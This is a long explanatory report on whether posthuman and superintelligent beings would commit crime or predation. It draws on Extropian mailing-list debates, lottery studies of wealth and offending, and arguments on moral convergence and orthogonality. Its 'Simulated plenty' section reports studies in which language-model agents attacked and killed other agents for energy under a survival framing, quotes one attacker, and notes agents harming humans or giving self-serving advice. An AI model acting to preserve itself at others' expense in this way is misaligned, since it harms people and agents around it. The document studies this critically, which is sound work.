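# Crime and Predation among Posthuman and Superintelligent Beings

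## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Crime and predation among posthuman and superintelligent beings is a small subject within speculation about the far future. Philosophers, economists and writers on artificial intelligence have asked whether minds much more capable than ours, living amid great material wealth, would still rob, coerce, deceive or destroy one another or weaker beings, and what could protect any victims. Nobody has observed such a being, so every answer rests on argument and analogy drawn from human history, biology, mathematical models of conflict, and experiments on present AI systems.

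Much of the disagreement is about what words mean. Someone who expects no crime in such a future may mean that nobody will get hurt, or only that there will be no laws to break.

### The beings and their circumstances

Nick Bostrom's *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008) defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general central capacity (healthspan, cognition or emotion) that greatly exceeds anything a current human could reach without new technology. A person who stayed fit for five centuries would qualify, even with an ordinary mind and ordinary emotions. The definition would also include a machine with no human ancestry. For convenience, this report uses the word more narrowly, for beings that descend or develop from humans.

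A being can meet the definition of a posthuman without being morally good. Bostrom imagines a 170-year-old posthuman who is always ready to help those who suffer misfortune, but this kindness is a detail he added to the example. He argues only that some posthuman lives would be very good, allows that others would be horrible, and sets aside conflicts between humans and posthumans as a separate matter.

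AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?* quotes Bostrom's 2014 book, which defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". A chess program does not qualify because it excels at only one thing. According to the EA Forum's topic page on the term, a superintelligence could be a machine or a modified biological being, so the category overlaps with the posthuman. The page also lists collective superintelligence as one form, which is relevant here because the members of a collective could in principle prey on each other.

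Post-scarcity is the condition in which ordinary material wants cost almost nothing to meet, though some goods remain limited. A June 2002 message to the Extropians mailing list gives the example of a character in an online game. The bits that make up the character are worthless. The player owns the operators' obligation to treat those bits in a special way, and copying the file does not copy that obligation.

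### Crime, predation, coercion, deception

Crime is conduct that an authority forbids and punishes. Émile Durkheim, a founder of sociology, argued in the 1890s that no society could be free of it. He defined a crime as an act that offends certain very strong collective sentiments. To abolish crime, a society would have to instil those sentiments in everyone, strongly enough to overcome all contrary ones. But people with such heightened feelings would start to take offence at lesser faults, which would then become crimes. In his example of a society of saints, small failings would cause the scandal that serious offences cause elsewhere. This is a good argument that condemnation would persist, but it gives no reason to expect victims. If a cloister is scandalised by a monk who comes late to prayers, his lateness is a crime in Durkheim's sense even though nobody has lost anything by it.

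The Extropians ran into the same ambiguity. *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000) describes them as a group of transhumanist futurists centred in California who wanted to push ahead with every technology as fast as possible and to get rid of governments. In April 2002 Rafal Smigrodzki proposed on their list defining crime as reprehensible behaviour that deserves inescapable and possibly violent punishment by society. Sill (2002) found this too fuzzy and instead defined it as a non-defensive act that deprives others of health, freedom or property. Smigrodzki (2002) replied that this definition roughly suited a libertarian setting but that the concept has a more general meaning. He was right about the word "crime", and Sill's definition is closer to one of predation.

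From here on, "predation" means gaining at another's expense without their free and informed consent, by force, threat, fraud or consumption. "Gain" includes anything the predator values, so the definition covers a sadist who wants only to watch. An act can be a crime without being predation, or the reverse. The buyer of a banned drug commits a crime but preys on no one, and when Atkins (2002) argued about prisons with another Extropian, Lee Corbin, the two agreed that drug offences should not be crimes at all. A slave owner in a state that permits slavery preys on people daily without breaking the law. A message to the SL4 mailing list in October 2004 predicted that legal systems will be absent or unrecognisable after a singularity, the point at which greater-than-human intelligence transforms the world. If so, the term "crime" may stop applying, but the question of who preys on whom would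 remain.

Coercion is getting compliance by threatening to make the target worse off. In the encyclopedia entry *Coercion*, Kiener distinguishes this volitional kind from physical coercion, which moves or confines a body by force. Whether a proposal would make the target worse off depends on the baseline used for comparison. Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article shaped the debate, distinguished what normally happens (the statistical baseline) from what morality requires (the moral baseline). In his example, an owner who beats his slave every morning proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer relative to the statistical baseline, because the slave is normally beaten, but a threat relative to the moral baseline, because he should not be beaten at all.

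The choice of baseline matters a great deal between very unequal beings. A superintelligence that routinely dismantled its neighbours would, by the statistical baseline, be making a generous offer if it spared one in return for labour. The moral baseline avoids this absurd result, but it requires a view about what the weak are entitled to. Some philosophers reject moral baselines altogether. Kiener notes that, on their accounts, a police officer who orders a gunman to drop his weapon also coerces him. That usage seems sensible, since predators often use coercion and whoever protects their victims may need to use it too.

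*The Definition of Lying and Deception*, James Mahon's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses the traditional definition of deception, which is intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Deception is predatory only if the deceiver also means to gain by it. The deceiver need not lie, or even speak. In one of Mahon's examples, someone packs a bag to make a thief think the house will be empty. In another, Pavel truthfully tells Trofim, who distrusts him, that he is going to Pinsk, so that Trofim will conclude he is going to Minsk. The philosopher Thomas Carson would loosen the definition so that the deceiver need only fail to believe that the planted belief is true. His version would cover a mind that plants whatever belief is useful without checking whether it is true.

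Three sorts of harm are not predation, and most of the confusion in this area comes from counting them as such. The first is harm from competition. The university handout *Coercion* (2026) reports Harry Frankfurt's example of a merchant who raises his prices, which leaves his customers worse off than before. Frankfurt observed that the merchant is merely making a poorer offer. A rival who wins all the customers with a better product is also merely competing. The second is harm from war between willing fighters, which both sides have consented to, provided that the consent is real and covers everyone the fighting harms. Few human wars would meet that condition, given conscripts and bystanders. The third is accidental harm, because whoever causes it neither intends the loss nor gains from it.

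Some harms fall between accident and predation. A being may know that its engineering project will boil its neighbours' ocean and proceed anyway, though it gains nothing from the ocean's loss. Strictly, this is reckless destruction rather than predation, but the distinction doesn't matter to the neighbours, and any account of their security has to cover such harm.

### The Extropians' thread of June 2002

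The Extropians discussed the question early and unusually directly. On 25 June 2002, a member who signed himself Alex wrote that there would still be crime after the singularity for as long as "WE survive in some form or another", but he doubted whether anyone could say what would count as crime. He asked whether deleting an uploaded consciousness (a mind copied from a brain and run on a computer) would be murder or just emptying the recycle bin, and whether sawing off a cyborg's leg would be assault with a deadly weapon or criminal damage.

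Thomas Cowper (2002), who quoted the post in his reply, doubted that the exercise was possible. He argued that if a singularity is by definition the point past which prediction fails, the useful subject is the period before it, when criminals will exploit new technology and the police will have to cope. Alex's answer was pessimistic about that period too. He wrote that controls on a technology arrive after criminals have begun to use it, and he complained of a general consensus that the singularity would turn the world into a "happy, smiley place".

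Anders Sandberg (2002), later a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, agreed with Alex that crime would remain but expected its consequences and frequency to change. Where people keep backup copies, killing a body would be closer to assault and vandalism than to "real" murder. Where anybody can replicate most possessions, theft would be more like software piracy or stealing post-it notes. He thought rational selfishness would be a strong factor in a society of very smart agents. Altruism and a sense of justice are as much a part of human nature as criminality, and he expected all of them to expand in scope. His main worry was the growing destructive power of individuals, for which he listed possible remedies.

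The reply to Sandberg was apparently from Alex again. He conceded the point about material possessions but said he had been thinking more of crime for power or resources, "in what ever form is valuable at the time". This is the best point in the exchange, because free copying makes theft trivial only for goods that anyone can copy.

These are informal messages with no data behind them, so they deserve little weight as forecasts. Cowper's objection has some force. Bostrom concedes something like it in *Transhumanist Values*, where he compares our understanding of posthuman concerns and social relations to a chimpanzee's understanding of human ones. The objection weakens predictions about what such beings would enjoy or resent more than it weakens arguments from general conditions, such as the fact that two agents cannot both consume the same piece of matter.

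The choice of definition can remove most of the crime from a discussion without anyone behaving differently. This happened in an older exchange on the Cypherpunks list, a forum for advocates of cryptography. Garcia (1994) called cyberspace "essentially crime free" apart from fraud. When another member listed offences that people could commit there, a poster named Donald answered "Not a crime" to vilification, sedition, inciting violence and tax evasion.

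### Four hard cases

The first case is the destruction of one body of a person who has backups. Sandberg's comparison with assault assumes a particular view of what a person is. In another Extropian discussion that June, Bullsmith pointed out that believers in uploading need the claim that humans are identical to programs, not to the computers that run them. To show how odd this is, he added, in a passage quoted by Ramonsky (2002), that a diligent clerk with a pencil and a very long toilet roll could then run you too. If the claim is true, the victim loses a body, some time, and all experience since the last backup, which could be a second's worth or twenty years' worth. If it is false, the victim is dead and a duplicate inherits their property. The reply to Sandberg was closer to the second view, holding that destroying the continuously running consciousness is murder, whatever copies exist.

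Predation can be defined without settling this dispute. Under either view, an attacker who destroys the body by force, for gain and without consent has preyed on its owner. The two views differ on how grave the act is. Even on the milder view, an attacker who destroys the body and every backup commits murder.

Copying a mind without consent is a harder case, since the original still has everything it had. The Extropian who wrote about game characters was sceptical of copyright for this kind of reason, objecting that it lets one person restrict how another uses his own matter, time and energy. Applied to a mind, the argument overlooks two possible victims. The original's secrets are exposed, perhaps including its passwords, and it may lose any bargaining position they gave it. The copy, if it is a person, wakes up in someone else's possession without having agreed to anything, and anyone who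 puts it to work under threat is coercing it in the ordinary sense.

A being that copies people for their own benefit does not prey on them, because it gains nothing at their expense. It may still wrong them, and an authority might well make the copying a crime. In April 2002 Robert Bradbury argued on the list that uploading people against their will would violate the Extropian principle of self-direction. Another member thought that a compassionate superintelligence might well keep scans of everyone, up to date to a fraction of a second, to restore them after a calamity, and Corbin (2002) fully agreed.

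Persuasion that the target cannot resist does not fit the standard categories. It involves no threat, so it is not volitional coercion, and it is not deception if every statement is true and leaves no false belief. Sandberg drew the line by intuition in a 2001 message. He wrote that as a posthuman superintelligence he might reward rational behaviour and discourage irrational behaviour, but would not feel entitled to use force or "directly hack" people.

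One way to tell a hack from an argument is to ask whether the same method would have worked just as well for the opposite conclusion. This is a better test than irresistibility, because a valid proof is also irresistible to anyone who follows it. A proof passes the test because it would fail if its conclusion were false. A technique that could have produced either belief bypasses the target's judgement, and it makes sense to class it with force. This stretches the word only slightly, since physical coercion similarly bypasses a person's choice about what their body does. The test will be hard to apply in practice, particularly for a weaker mind that has only its own impression of having been convinced.

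In the final case, a powerful being takes matter that nobody uses, such as a dead asteroid or an uninhabited star system. This leaves no one worse off than before, and it is not a crime if no authority has allotted the matter. Taken alone, it is not predation either. Someone who believes that all beings are owed a share of the cosmos will object, again appealing to a moral baseline.

The case changes if the being keeps taking until nothing is left. It may then offer latecomers energy on harsh terms, which they accept because they have no alternative. In Kiener's summary, the philosopher David Zimmerman held that an offer can be coercive when the person making it actively prevents the other from being in a better situation, as when someone offers badly paid work while blocking the worker from seeking a job elsewhere. On that view, a long series of acquisitions can end in coercion even if each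 one was harmless and robbed no one.

### Want, profit and prevention

The subject divides into three questions: would such beings want to prey on others, would they gain from it, and could anyone stop them? Answering one doesn't answer the others, though people often suppose it does. A being with no wish to do harm may still prey for gain, and a malicious one may prey even at a loss to itself. An argument that predation will end because no one attempts it must therefore rule out both motives for every being capable of it. If the argument is instead that defences will hold, it can assume the worst about motives, but it then depends entirely on the defences. Sandberg's short message touches on all three questions. His remarks on altruism concern what such beings would want, those on rational selfishness what they would gain, and his worry about destructive power whether anyone could stop those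 who would still prey.

The possible answers also differ in how much predation they imply. "Some predation persists" is a very weak claim. Suppose that in a civilisation of a trillion minds, one in a billion commits a predatory act each year. Those thousand acts a year would refute anyone who expected none. Yet if each act has one victim, chosen at random, a mind that lived for a million years would have only about a one in a thousand chance of ever being a victim. Predation is common only if it shapes how most beings live, including what they guard and whom they dare to meet.

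Whether predation is catastrophic is a separate question, because harm depends on the size of the acts as well as their number. Predation could be common but mild if most of it were like Sandberg's stolen post-it notes. Extremely rare predation, say a thousand acts a year, would still be ruinous if a single act could destroy the whole civilisation.

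## Would abundance remove the reasons for crime?

The simplest argument for a peaceful future is that crime comes from want and post-scarcity ends want, so post-scarcity ends crime. On this view, stealing would stop being worth the trouble once goods were free, even if no one became kinder.

### The argument from want

The classic version comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He supposes that nature has given every person, with no labour and no risk, everything that "his most voracious appetites can want". Hume thinks the other social virtues would flourish in that condition, but nobody would ever have dreamed of justice, by which he means chiefly the rules of property. If someone takes an object of mine, I can just reach for another as good, so there is no point in calling the first one mine.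 As evidence, he cites air and water, which people need more than anything else but leave in common because there is enough. He adds that a country with plenty of land and little water may have property in water and none in land.

Extreme want has the same effect in his account. After a shipwreck, survivors may seize whatever will save them, regardless of who owned it. Property therefore belongs to the middle condition in which people usually live, where goods are limited but work can produce more.

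This is a persuasive account of property, but it falls well short of showing that nobody would be harmed. Hume treats abundance and kindness as separate changes to the human condition, and he names "perfect rapaciousness and malice" as another possibility. His retelling of the poets' golden age includes both rivers of wine and milk and the absence of avarice, ambition and cruelty, and he thinks the absence of these vices mattered more. Abundance would not remove the motive of a being that harms others for the sake of harming them.

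Hume's reasoning also assumes that whatever is taken can be replaced. A stolen pear can be, because the next pear is as good, but a victim who loses their body, the company of a particular friend, or the only copy of a memory can't get an equivalent. Technology might make some of these replaceable. For example, backups would make bodies replaceable, on one view of what a person is. Until then, the abundance Hume describes covers only part of what a predator might take.

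A blogger writing as Singularity Utopia (2013) made a much blunter claim in *Why Will Singularity Abolish All Crime?*, which argues that the Singularity will end every kind of crime. Theft will stop when everything is free, the blogger says, and people who want drugs will print them. The blogger concedes that serial killers don't kill for resources, but calls them products of a callous civilisation shaped by scarcity. The post attributes sex crimes to "scarcity of power and scarcity of intelligence" and predicts that an explosion of intelligence will cure both.

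"Scarcity" has come to mean whatever an offender lacks, which makes the first premise true by definition. But it also makes the second premise much harder to satisfy, because post-scarcity would have to supply everyone with power as well as goods, which is impossible if that means power over other people.

The suggestion about serial killers is more interesting. If scarcity shapes character as well as incentives, its effects would outlast it and fade only as new minds grew up without it. But Singularity Utopia supports this mostly with business phrases, such as "hostile takeovers" and "making a killing", and with press reports that link psychopathy to wealth. Those reports are hard to reconcile with the idea that deprivation is the cause.

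### What happens when people get money

The first premise fits the fact that imprisonment is much more common among poor men than rich men, but poverty may not be the cause. *Does Wealth Inhibit Criminal Behavior?* (Cesarini, Isen and colleagues, 2025) reports that men in the poorest tenth of the American income distribution are 60 times as likely to receive a prison sentence over five years as men in the richest tenth. In Sweden, which has a far more generous welfare state, the ratio is 20. Whatever makes someone likely to offend, such as impulsiveness or a bad childhood, may also make them likely to be poor, and a criminal record makes it harder to earn a living.

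Lotteries offer a way to separate the two because they hand out money at random. *Does Wealth Inhibit Criminal Behavior?* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, matched Swedish lottery players to the national register of convictions. The sample had 354,034 observations on 280,783 adults, from prize-linked savings accounts, a subscription lottery and two kinds of scratch-card prize. The researchers grouped players so that only luck determined how much each person in a group won. In the subscription lottery, for example, they matched each big winner with up to 100 non-winners of the same age and sex who held the same number of tickets. They published their analysis plan before merging the lottery and crime data, which limited their freedom to search for a result.

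Cesarini and colleagues found no protective effect. A prize of one million kronor, about $150,000, raised the estimated risk of a conviction within seven years by 0.28 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The 95% confidence interval excluded any reduction larger than 0.16 points. To compare this result with the ordinary difference in crime between richer and poorer people, they converted each prize into the yearly income it could sustain. They could then rule out a causal effect even one fifth as large as that difference would predict.

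The 2025 version added about two million American observations from tax records. These records don't show how many tickets people bought, so the comparison was less direct. Cesarini and colleagues measured how much more often big winners from 2011 to 2014 went to prison than small winners from the same years. They then subtracted the same difference among people who would not win until eight years later. They estimated that an extra $100,000 raised the risk of imprisonment by 0.04 percentage points, which was again indistinguishable from zero, and the confidence interval excluded reductions larger than 0.07 points. About 1.2% of the sample went to prison over the period, so the largest reduction within the interval is roughly a sixteenth of the baseline risk.

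Winning money didn't detectably reduce offending in either country, even among winners in the bottom tenth by income or the top tenth by predicted risk of offending. The only statistically significant result in that exploratory analysis was an increase in convictions among the poorest Swedish winners, which the researchers rightly treat with caution because they ran many such comparisons. Parents' winnings didn't detectably change their children's offending either, although the Swedish estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the ordinary gap.

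Crime can also rise while a whole society is prosperous. The criminologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson pointed out in 1979 that reported crime in the United States rose through much of the 1960s, when prosperity was widespread, and that the increase slowed in the 1970s, when the economy was in trouble. They explained this with routine activity theory, which holds that a theft needs a willing offender, something worth taking and nobody guarding it. Prosperity creates more opportunities for theft because it fills houses with portable valuables and takes people out of those houses for much of the day. National trends have many causes, and official figures miss unreported crimes, so this is weaker evidence than a lottery. But the theory describes a way that wealth can increase crime, and it would apply wherever there was still something worth taking.

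By contrast, Cesarini and colleagues review several studies in which supporting poor people reduced offending or withdrawing support increased it. The payments most like a guaranteed income were in a 2010 study by Randall Akee and colleagues of families who received about $4,000 a year from casino profits. Their children were 17.9 percentage points less likely to have committed a minor crime by age 21, though the margin of error was wide and there was no clear change in more serious offences. An experiment in the 1970s found that payments to released prisoners reduced reoffending, but a larger follow-up found no effect. When Denmark cut its support for refugees, property crime rose.

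One explanation for the conflict is that these programmes changed more than income. In several of the American ones, people who committed crimes lost their payments, so the money was partly a reward for good behaviour. If that is what reduced crime, the result doesn't carry over to a world where goods are free to everyone, because no one there would have payments to lose. Only an authority that controlled the supply of goods could deter crime by threatening to withhold them, and it would be relying on scarcity to do so.

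Even so, material need clearly causes some crime. Several studies that Cesarini and colleagues cite found that crimes for money increase when welfare recipients run short before their next payment. Drug offences and domestic violence are more common when the money arrives. Abundance seems likely to produce a similar pattern, with less crime to pay for necessities and as much or more crime committed for other reasons.

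### Why a windfall is an imperfect test

Post-scarcity would change everyone's circumstances at once, whereas a lottery makes only one person richer. The lottery winner's friends still need money, any enemies are still enemies, and the winner has become a better target. Post-scarcity might also change customs, since people would have little reason to admire a clever thief if nobody needed to steal.

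The prizes were also small compared with the abundance the argument is about. Most of the useful variation in Sweden was below $900,000, which is enough for a comfortable life but not enough to end material limits. Even Swedes who don't win have most of their basic needs met, so the Swedish data test only whether more wealth reduces crime among such people. Hume's argument suggests that meeting those needs in the first place would have a larger effect. The American results partly address this limitation, because the United States imprisons many more people and has a thinner safety net, but even poor Americans who buy lottery tickets aren't as desperate as shipwrecked sailors.

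Winners are also adults whose characters are already settled. Anyone who agrees with Singularity Utopia that scarcity deforms the mind will say that the money came too late to change them. The null results for winners' children weaken this objection but don't refute it, because those children still grow up in a society shaped by scarcity.

Finally, the studies measure convictions, which are evidence of crime in the legal sense but not necessarily of predation. Traffic offences are the most common type in the Swedish data. For crimes of economic gain alone, the estimate is again close to zero, but its standard error is large enough that the true effect could be a reduction of about 13% per $100,000. A reduction of that size would matter to victims, but most of these crimes would still occur.

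The human evidence as a whole makes it very unlikely that a personal lack of money explains most crime in rich societies. It is a much weaker guide to crime in a society that has never experienced shortage.

### Simulated plenty

Unlike a lottery, a simulation can give everyone enough at once. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) describes one modeled on Sugarscape, a classic computer simulation in which simple agents gather a resource on a grid. The new simulation used eight language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the agents. An agent used two units of energy to move and one to stay still, gained 50 from each energy source it reached, and died when it ran out. It could share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a nearby agent and take its energy. The instructions described these rules and gave the agents no goal.

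To test extreme scarcity, the researchers put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no more anywhere on the grid. OpenAI's GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. One attacker told its victim, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." The victim had at most 20 units, so killing it could extend the attacker's survival by no more than 20 steps, even if the attacker stood still.

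The results under plenty are much less clear, and the argument from want depends on comparing plenty with scarcity. The researchers disabled attacks in the abundant-energy run they used to study reproduction. In longer runs with energy sources that grew back and a population limit of 60, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes attacked, while other models didn't. GPT-4o also shared a great deal in these runs. Masumori and Ikegami give no attack rate for them comparable to the 83.3%. The experiment shows that some models kill when starving and suggests that they don't entirely stop when fed, but it doesn't measure how much difference food makes.

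Even the figures for scarcity are uncertain. The researchers don't state the number of trials, and every rate they report is a multiple of one sixth, so 83.3% may well mean five trials out of six. Adding one sentence that told the agent it was a player in a simulation game cut GPT-4o's rate to 16.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, but left Gemini 2.5 Pro's at 50%. Masumori and Ikegami take GPT-4o's drop as a sign that its earlier attacks reflected a real survival instinct. It seems at least as likely that the models were continuing the kind of story suggested by the prompt, which mentioned death and offered killing as a way to get energy. Much more capable models have also been released since.

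*Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) describes a second simulation, in which language-model agents with scarce, moderate or abundant resources chose between sharing them fairly, cooperating, and exploiting others in ways that harmed humans. Some models almost never transgressed, but others did so up to 36 times in a single simulation even when resources were abundant, which suggests that want is not the only reason for such behaviour.

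Agents' aims and situation seem to matter as well as their supplies. In *The Energy Society* (2026), where agents stop operating once they have used up their budget of generated text, some gave the others self-serving advice when the setting was competitive. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) describes a run in which resources were scarce and the agents' instructions stressed their own survival and reproduction. One agent judged another of its own type to be the most dangerous rival for a "reproductive niche" and attacked it repeatedly. A coalition of cooperative agents then killed the weakened victim and, after it, the attacker. This is one case, and the instructions had made the agent selfish. But the rivalry was over a place in the next generation as well as over food, and more food for everyone wouldn't let every agent come first.

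None of these agents is a posthuman or a superintelligence, and they learned from human writing, which is full of stories about what desperate people do. But their behavior adds to the human evidence by showing that agents in identical circumstances can differ completely in how they treat one another, so knowing the supply of goods isn't enough to predict predation.

### Goods that only some can have

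The second premise, that post-scarcity ends want, is also doubtful. Some goods are valuable only because others don't have them. In the 1970s, the economist Fred Hirsch called these positional goods and compared competition for them to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees better. However rich a society becomes, at most half of its members can be above the median in anything, and only one can be the first to prove a given theorem.

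Prestige is the usual example of a positional good, but power matters more here. Commanding others requires followers, and not everyone can have more followers than masters. Military strength is also positional when a being wants to be stronger than its neighbours. If every one of these beings doubles its arsenal, none is safer relative to the rest, and there are twice as many weapons. Abundance can't multiply positional goods, and they include some of the things people have fought over most bitterly. The Extropian who replied to Sandberg was getting at this when he spoke of crime for power in a world where possessions were free.

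Positional goods don't make predation inevitable. People pursue rank through chess tournaments and scientific prizes without robbing anyone. A society can also create more ways to gain status. A mediocre mathematician may be the best gardener in town, and a trillion minds could form many communities, each with its own rankings. A being that wanted only the feeling of being admired could live in a simulation full of admirers, who would lose nothing if they had no minds of their own.

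These remedies work only for beings that will accept them. A ruler who wants to govern actual people won't be content with simulated ones, and the winner of a minor league knows that it is minor. Posthumans might edit the desire for rank out of themselves, but the resulting peace would come mostly from that change in what they wanted rather than from abundance.

### How long the energy would last

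Ordinary goods are limited too, because making and running anything takes energy. In *The One God Hypothesis, a Post-Singularity Scenario*, Frohlich (2014) argues against the expectation of post-scarcity on the grounds that any mind needs an orderly physical structure to run on and usable energy, both of which the laws of thermodynamics make finite. Scarcity therefore follows from physics, and leaving biology behind will not end it.

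He gives no figures, but it is easy to work some out. Humanity now uses energy at a rate of roughly 2 × 10^13 watts, and the stars of the Milky Way together give off roughly 10^37 watts. If energy use grows by 1% a year, the number of years it takes to get from the first figure to the second is

ln(10^37 ÷ (2 × 10^13)) ÷ ln(1.01) ≈ 54.6 ÷ 0.00995 ≈ 5,500.

If civilisation's energy use grew by 1% a year, it would reach the Sun's whole output, about 4 × 10^26 watts, after about 3,100 years, and the whole galaxy's after about 5,500. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so even a ship travelling at the speed of light would have crossed only a small part of it by then. Civilisation would need the entire galaxy's power long before it could reach most of the galaxy's stars. Even at 0.1% a year, energy use would reach the galaxy's output in about 55,000 years, which is still less time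 than light needs to cross the galaxy.

More territory doesn't solve the problem either. At 1% growth, demand doubles every 70 years, so a second galaxy of the same size, if one were within reach, would meet demand for only another 70 years. The volume of a sphere expanding at the speed of light grows as the cube of its age. Its yearly growth rate is three divided by its age in years, which falls below 1% after 300 years, so demand that grows by a steady percentage must eventually outrun it.

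The sum shows that growth in energy use must stop fairly soon by cosmic standards, but not why it will stop. It could stop because everyone has enough. A trillion minds that shared the Sun's output equally would each have about 20 times as much power as all of humanity uses today. If their numbers and appetites stayed constant, they would have abundance in every ordinary sense for as long as the Sun kept shining. So a finite supply doesn't by itself produce want, and Frohlich is too quick to infer one from the other.

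Scarcity in Frohlich's scenario comes from a particular desire. His transhumans have rewired their brains for bliss, no longer need anyone's company or help, and want to prolong the bliss for as long as possible. Every unit of energy that someone else uses shortens the time such a being could live. Resources would therefore be scarce for it from the start, even with most stars untouched, as they would be for a being that wanted as many copies of itself as matter allows. Frohlich concludes that each transhuman would do best to eliminate all the others. That doesn't follow without further argument, since a war could end the very long life that the being hopes to prolong, and he himself calls the hypothesis speculation. But he is right that for some goals, no amount of resources is enough.

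A few beings with such goals could be enough to cause conflict. Suppose almost everyone in a galactic civilisation is content with a fixed share of its energy, while one group, which starts with a billionth of the total, wants 1% more each year. After about 2,100 years the group would want all of it. The others would have to stop its growth well before then, by agreement or by force, or give up their shares.

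## Would greater intelligence make minds more moral?

A group that wants 1% more energy every year, regardless of the harm to its neighbours, seems to be making a moral mistake, and many people expect that a much more intelligent mind would recognise the mistake. If they are right, a superintelligence would be safe to live beside even when it could gain a lot by robbing us, because it would understand why robbing us is wrong.

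### The convergence argument

This expectation implies that minds with very different starting points would converge on similar values as they became more intelligent. It needs three premises:

1. There are moral truths, or requirements of reason, that forbid preying on others.
2. A sufficiently intelligent mind discovers them.
3. A mind that discovers them acts on them, even when it would gain by doing otherwise.

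The arguments that greater intelligence would make minds more moral have some merit. Mathematicians from different cultures accept the same theorems, so there could also be moral truths that any good enough reasoner would reach. People also sometimes give up a profitable practice because someone convinces them it is wrong.

The usual objection to the first premise is that there are no moral truths. A less familiar one is that the moral truths may not protect us. Suppose the correct morality requires everyone to produce as much happiness as possible, and a superintelligence could turn our planet into minds far happier than ours. It would then be doing the right thing if it took the planet without our consent, for the sake of something it values, but this would still be predation as defined here. The argument therefore works only if the correct morality forbids using some individuals for the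 benefit of others.

### Predation as inconsistency

Immanuel Kant's ethics is the best-known candidate for a morality that reason alone could reach, and it condemns force and fraud in particular. Kant held that it is wrong to act on a policy you could not will everyone to adopt. In his example, a man borrows money on a promise he doesn't intend to keep. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, so the man relies on other people's honesty while exempting himself. On this view predation is a kind of inconsistency, and an intelligent mind might well find and remove inconsistencies in its own policies without any special moral sense.

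In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), the philosopher Steve Petersen writes that Kantians such as Christine Korsgaard think seeking a consistent policy for acting in the world is enough to make an agent ethical. If they are right, and if intelligence requires that sort of consistency, every superintelligence will be ethical. Petersen doesn't rely on this argument because of an objection from Allan Gibbard, who thinks there could be a perfectly coherent Caligula whose aim is to maximise suffering.

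Gibbard's Caligula could apply his policy to himself, gladly letting everyone adopt it and volunteering for torture if that would add most to total suffering. A Kantian can answer that Caligula must at least value his own power to choose, so he can't consistently deny that the same power has value in his victims. But "my choices matter to me" doesn't contradict "your choices don't matter to me", just as loving your own children doesn't contradict indifference to a stranger's. The Kantian still has to show that the power to choose is valuable no matter who has it or who is judging, which is most of what the argument was supposed to prove.

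### Petersen's argument from learning a goal

Petersen's own argument starts with how a machine could come to have a goal at all. He points out that the goal of Bostrom's example superintelligence, to maximise the number of paperclips, is much less simple than it sounds. It is unclear whether staples count, or whether a paperclip counts if it is 20 nanometres long or can never hold paper because all the paper has become paperclips. Programmers couldn't settle every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal is.

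Learning a goal requires a standard of correctness, which leads to what Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If the machine revises its goal to meet a deeper standard, that standard was its real goal all along. If it has no such standard, the revision is arbitrary and the machine has learned nothing. Petersen's solution is for the machine to seek coherence. It tries to fit its possible goals together with its plans and its beliefs about the world, and treats all of them as open to revision. Coherence is too formal to be a goal, but it can rule goals out. Petersen thinks people reason like this too. When Scrooge comes to prefer cheer to money, we think he has found a better goal, not just a different one.

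Coherence also has to hold over time. Petersen uses the example of Hortense, a character Sharon Street developed from an example of Derek Parfit's. Hortense cares about her pain in the normal way, except that she is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. She books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. But she knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and try to cancel, so she has to consider hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. To avoid this sort of conflict with itself, an agent must treat its later selves as partners when it plans.

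Petersen argues that for software that can split and copy itself, there is no sharp line between a later self and a separate descendant, so the partnership extends to descendants. He then extends it back to the machine's designers, since the machine is their descendant. Their intentions are its best guide to what its goal means, so it would make useful paperclips in the numbers people want. Even if its designer were a mad scientist bent on revenge, her goals would be tied to those of other humans. The machine would end up trying to reconcile everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

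Petersen's argument is ingenious because it avoids the gap between knowing what is right and doing it. The machine takes other people's goals into account while it is still working out its own, so it doesn't first discover a moral truth and then need a reason to obey it.

The step backwards is the least convincing. An agent cares about its successors because they will carry out its aims, and that reason doesn't apply to its predecessors. A woman whose parents raised her to run the family protection racket can understand what they wanted and refuse to do it. We would admire her, but a machine with the same freedom could understand what its well-meaning designers wanted and refuse to do that. Two agents can also differ in important ways without a sharp line between them, as day and night do. Reconciling everyone's goals could also go badly for a minority. If the machine counts the goals of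 a trillion copies of itself, those copies could easily outvote humanity.

Petersen gives only about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical, because his argument needs several plausible claims to all be true. He also makes an exception for goals simple enough to specify exactly, such as maximising the number of objects of a given alloy, shape and size. Even if this personal judgement of the odds is right, 30% is far too low for anyone to rely on intelligence alone for their safety.

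### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012) presents the main opposing view in *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning one an agent pursues for its own sake. He pictures intelligence and goals as perpendicular axes on a graph, with a possible mind at nearly every point. There are minor exceptions, since a very stupid mind may be unable to hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

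Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. These skills are useful for any purpose. The ability to foresee how people will react helps both a nurse and a swindler, and it could also help a mind that wanted only to count the grains of sand on a particular island. Getting better at planning the count would not by itself make that mind want anything else.

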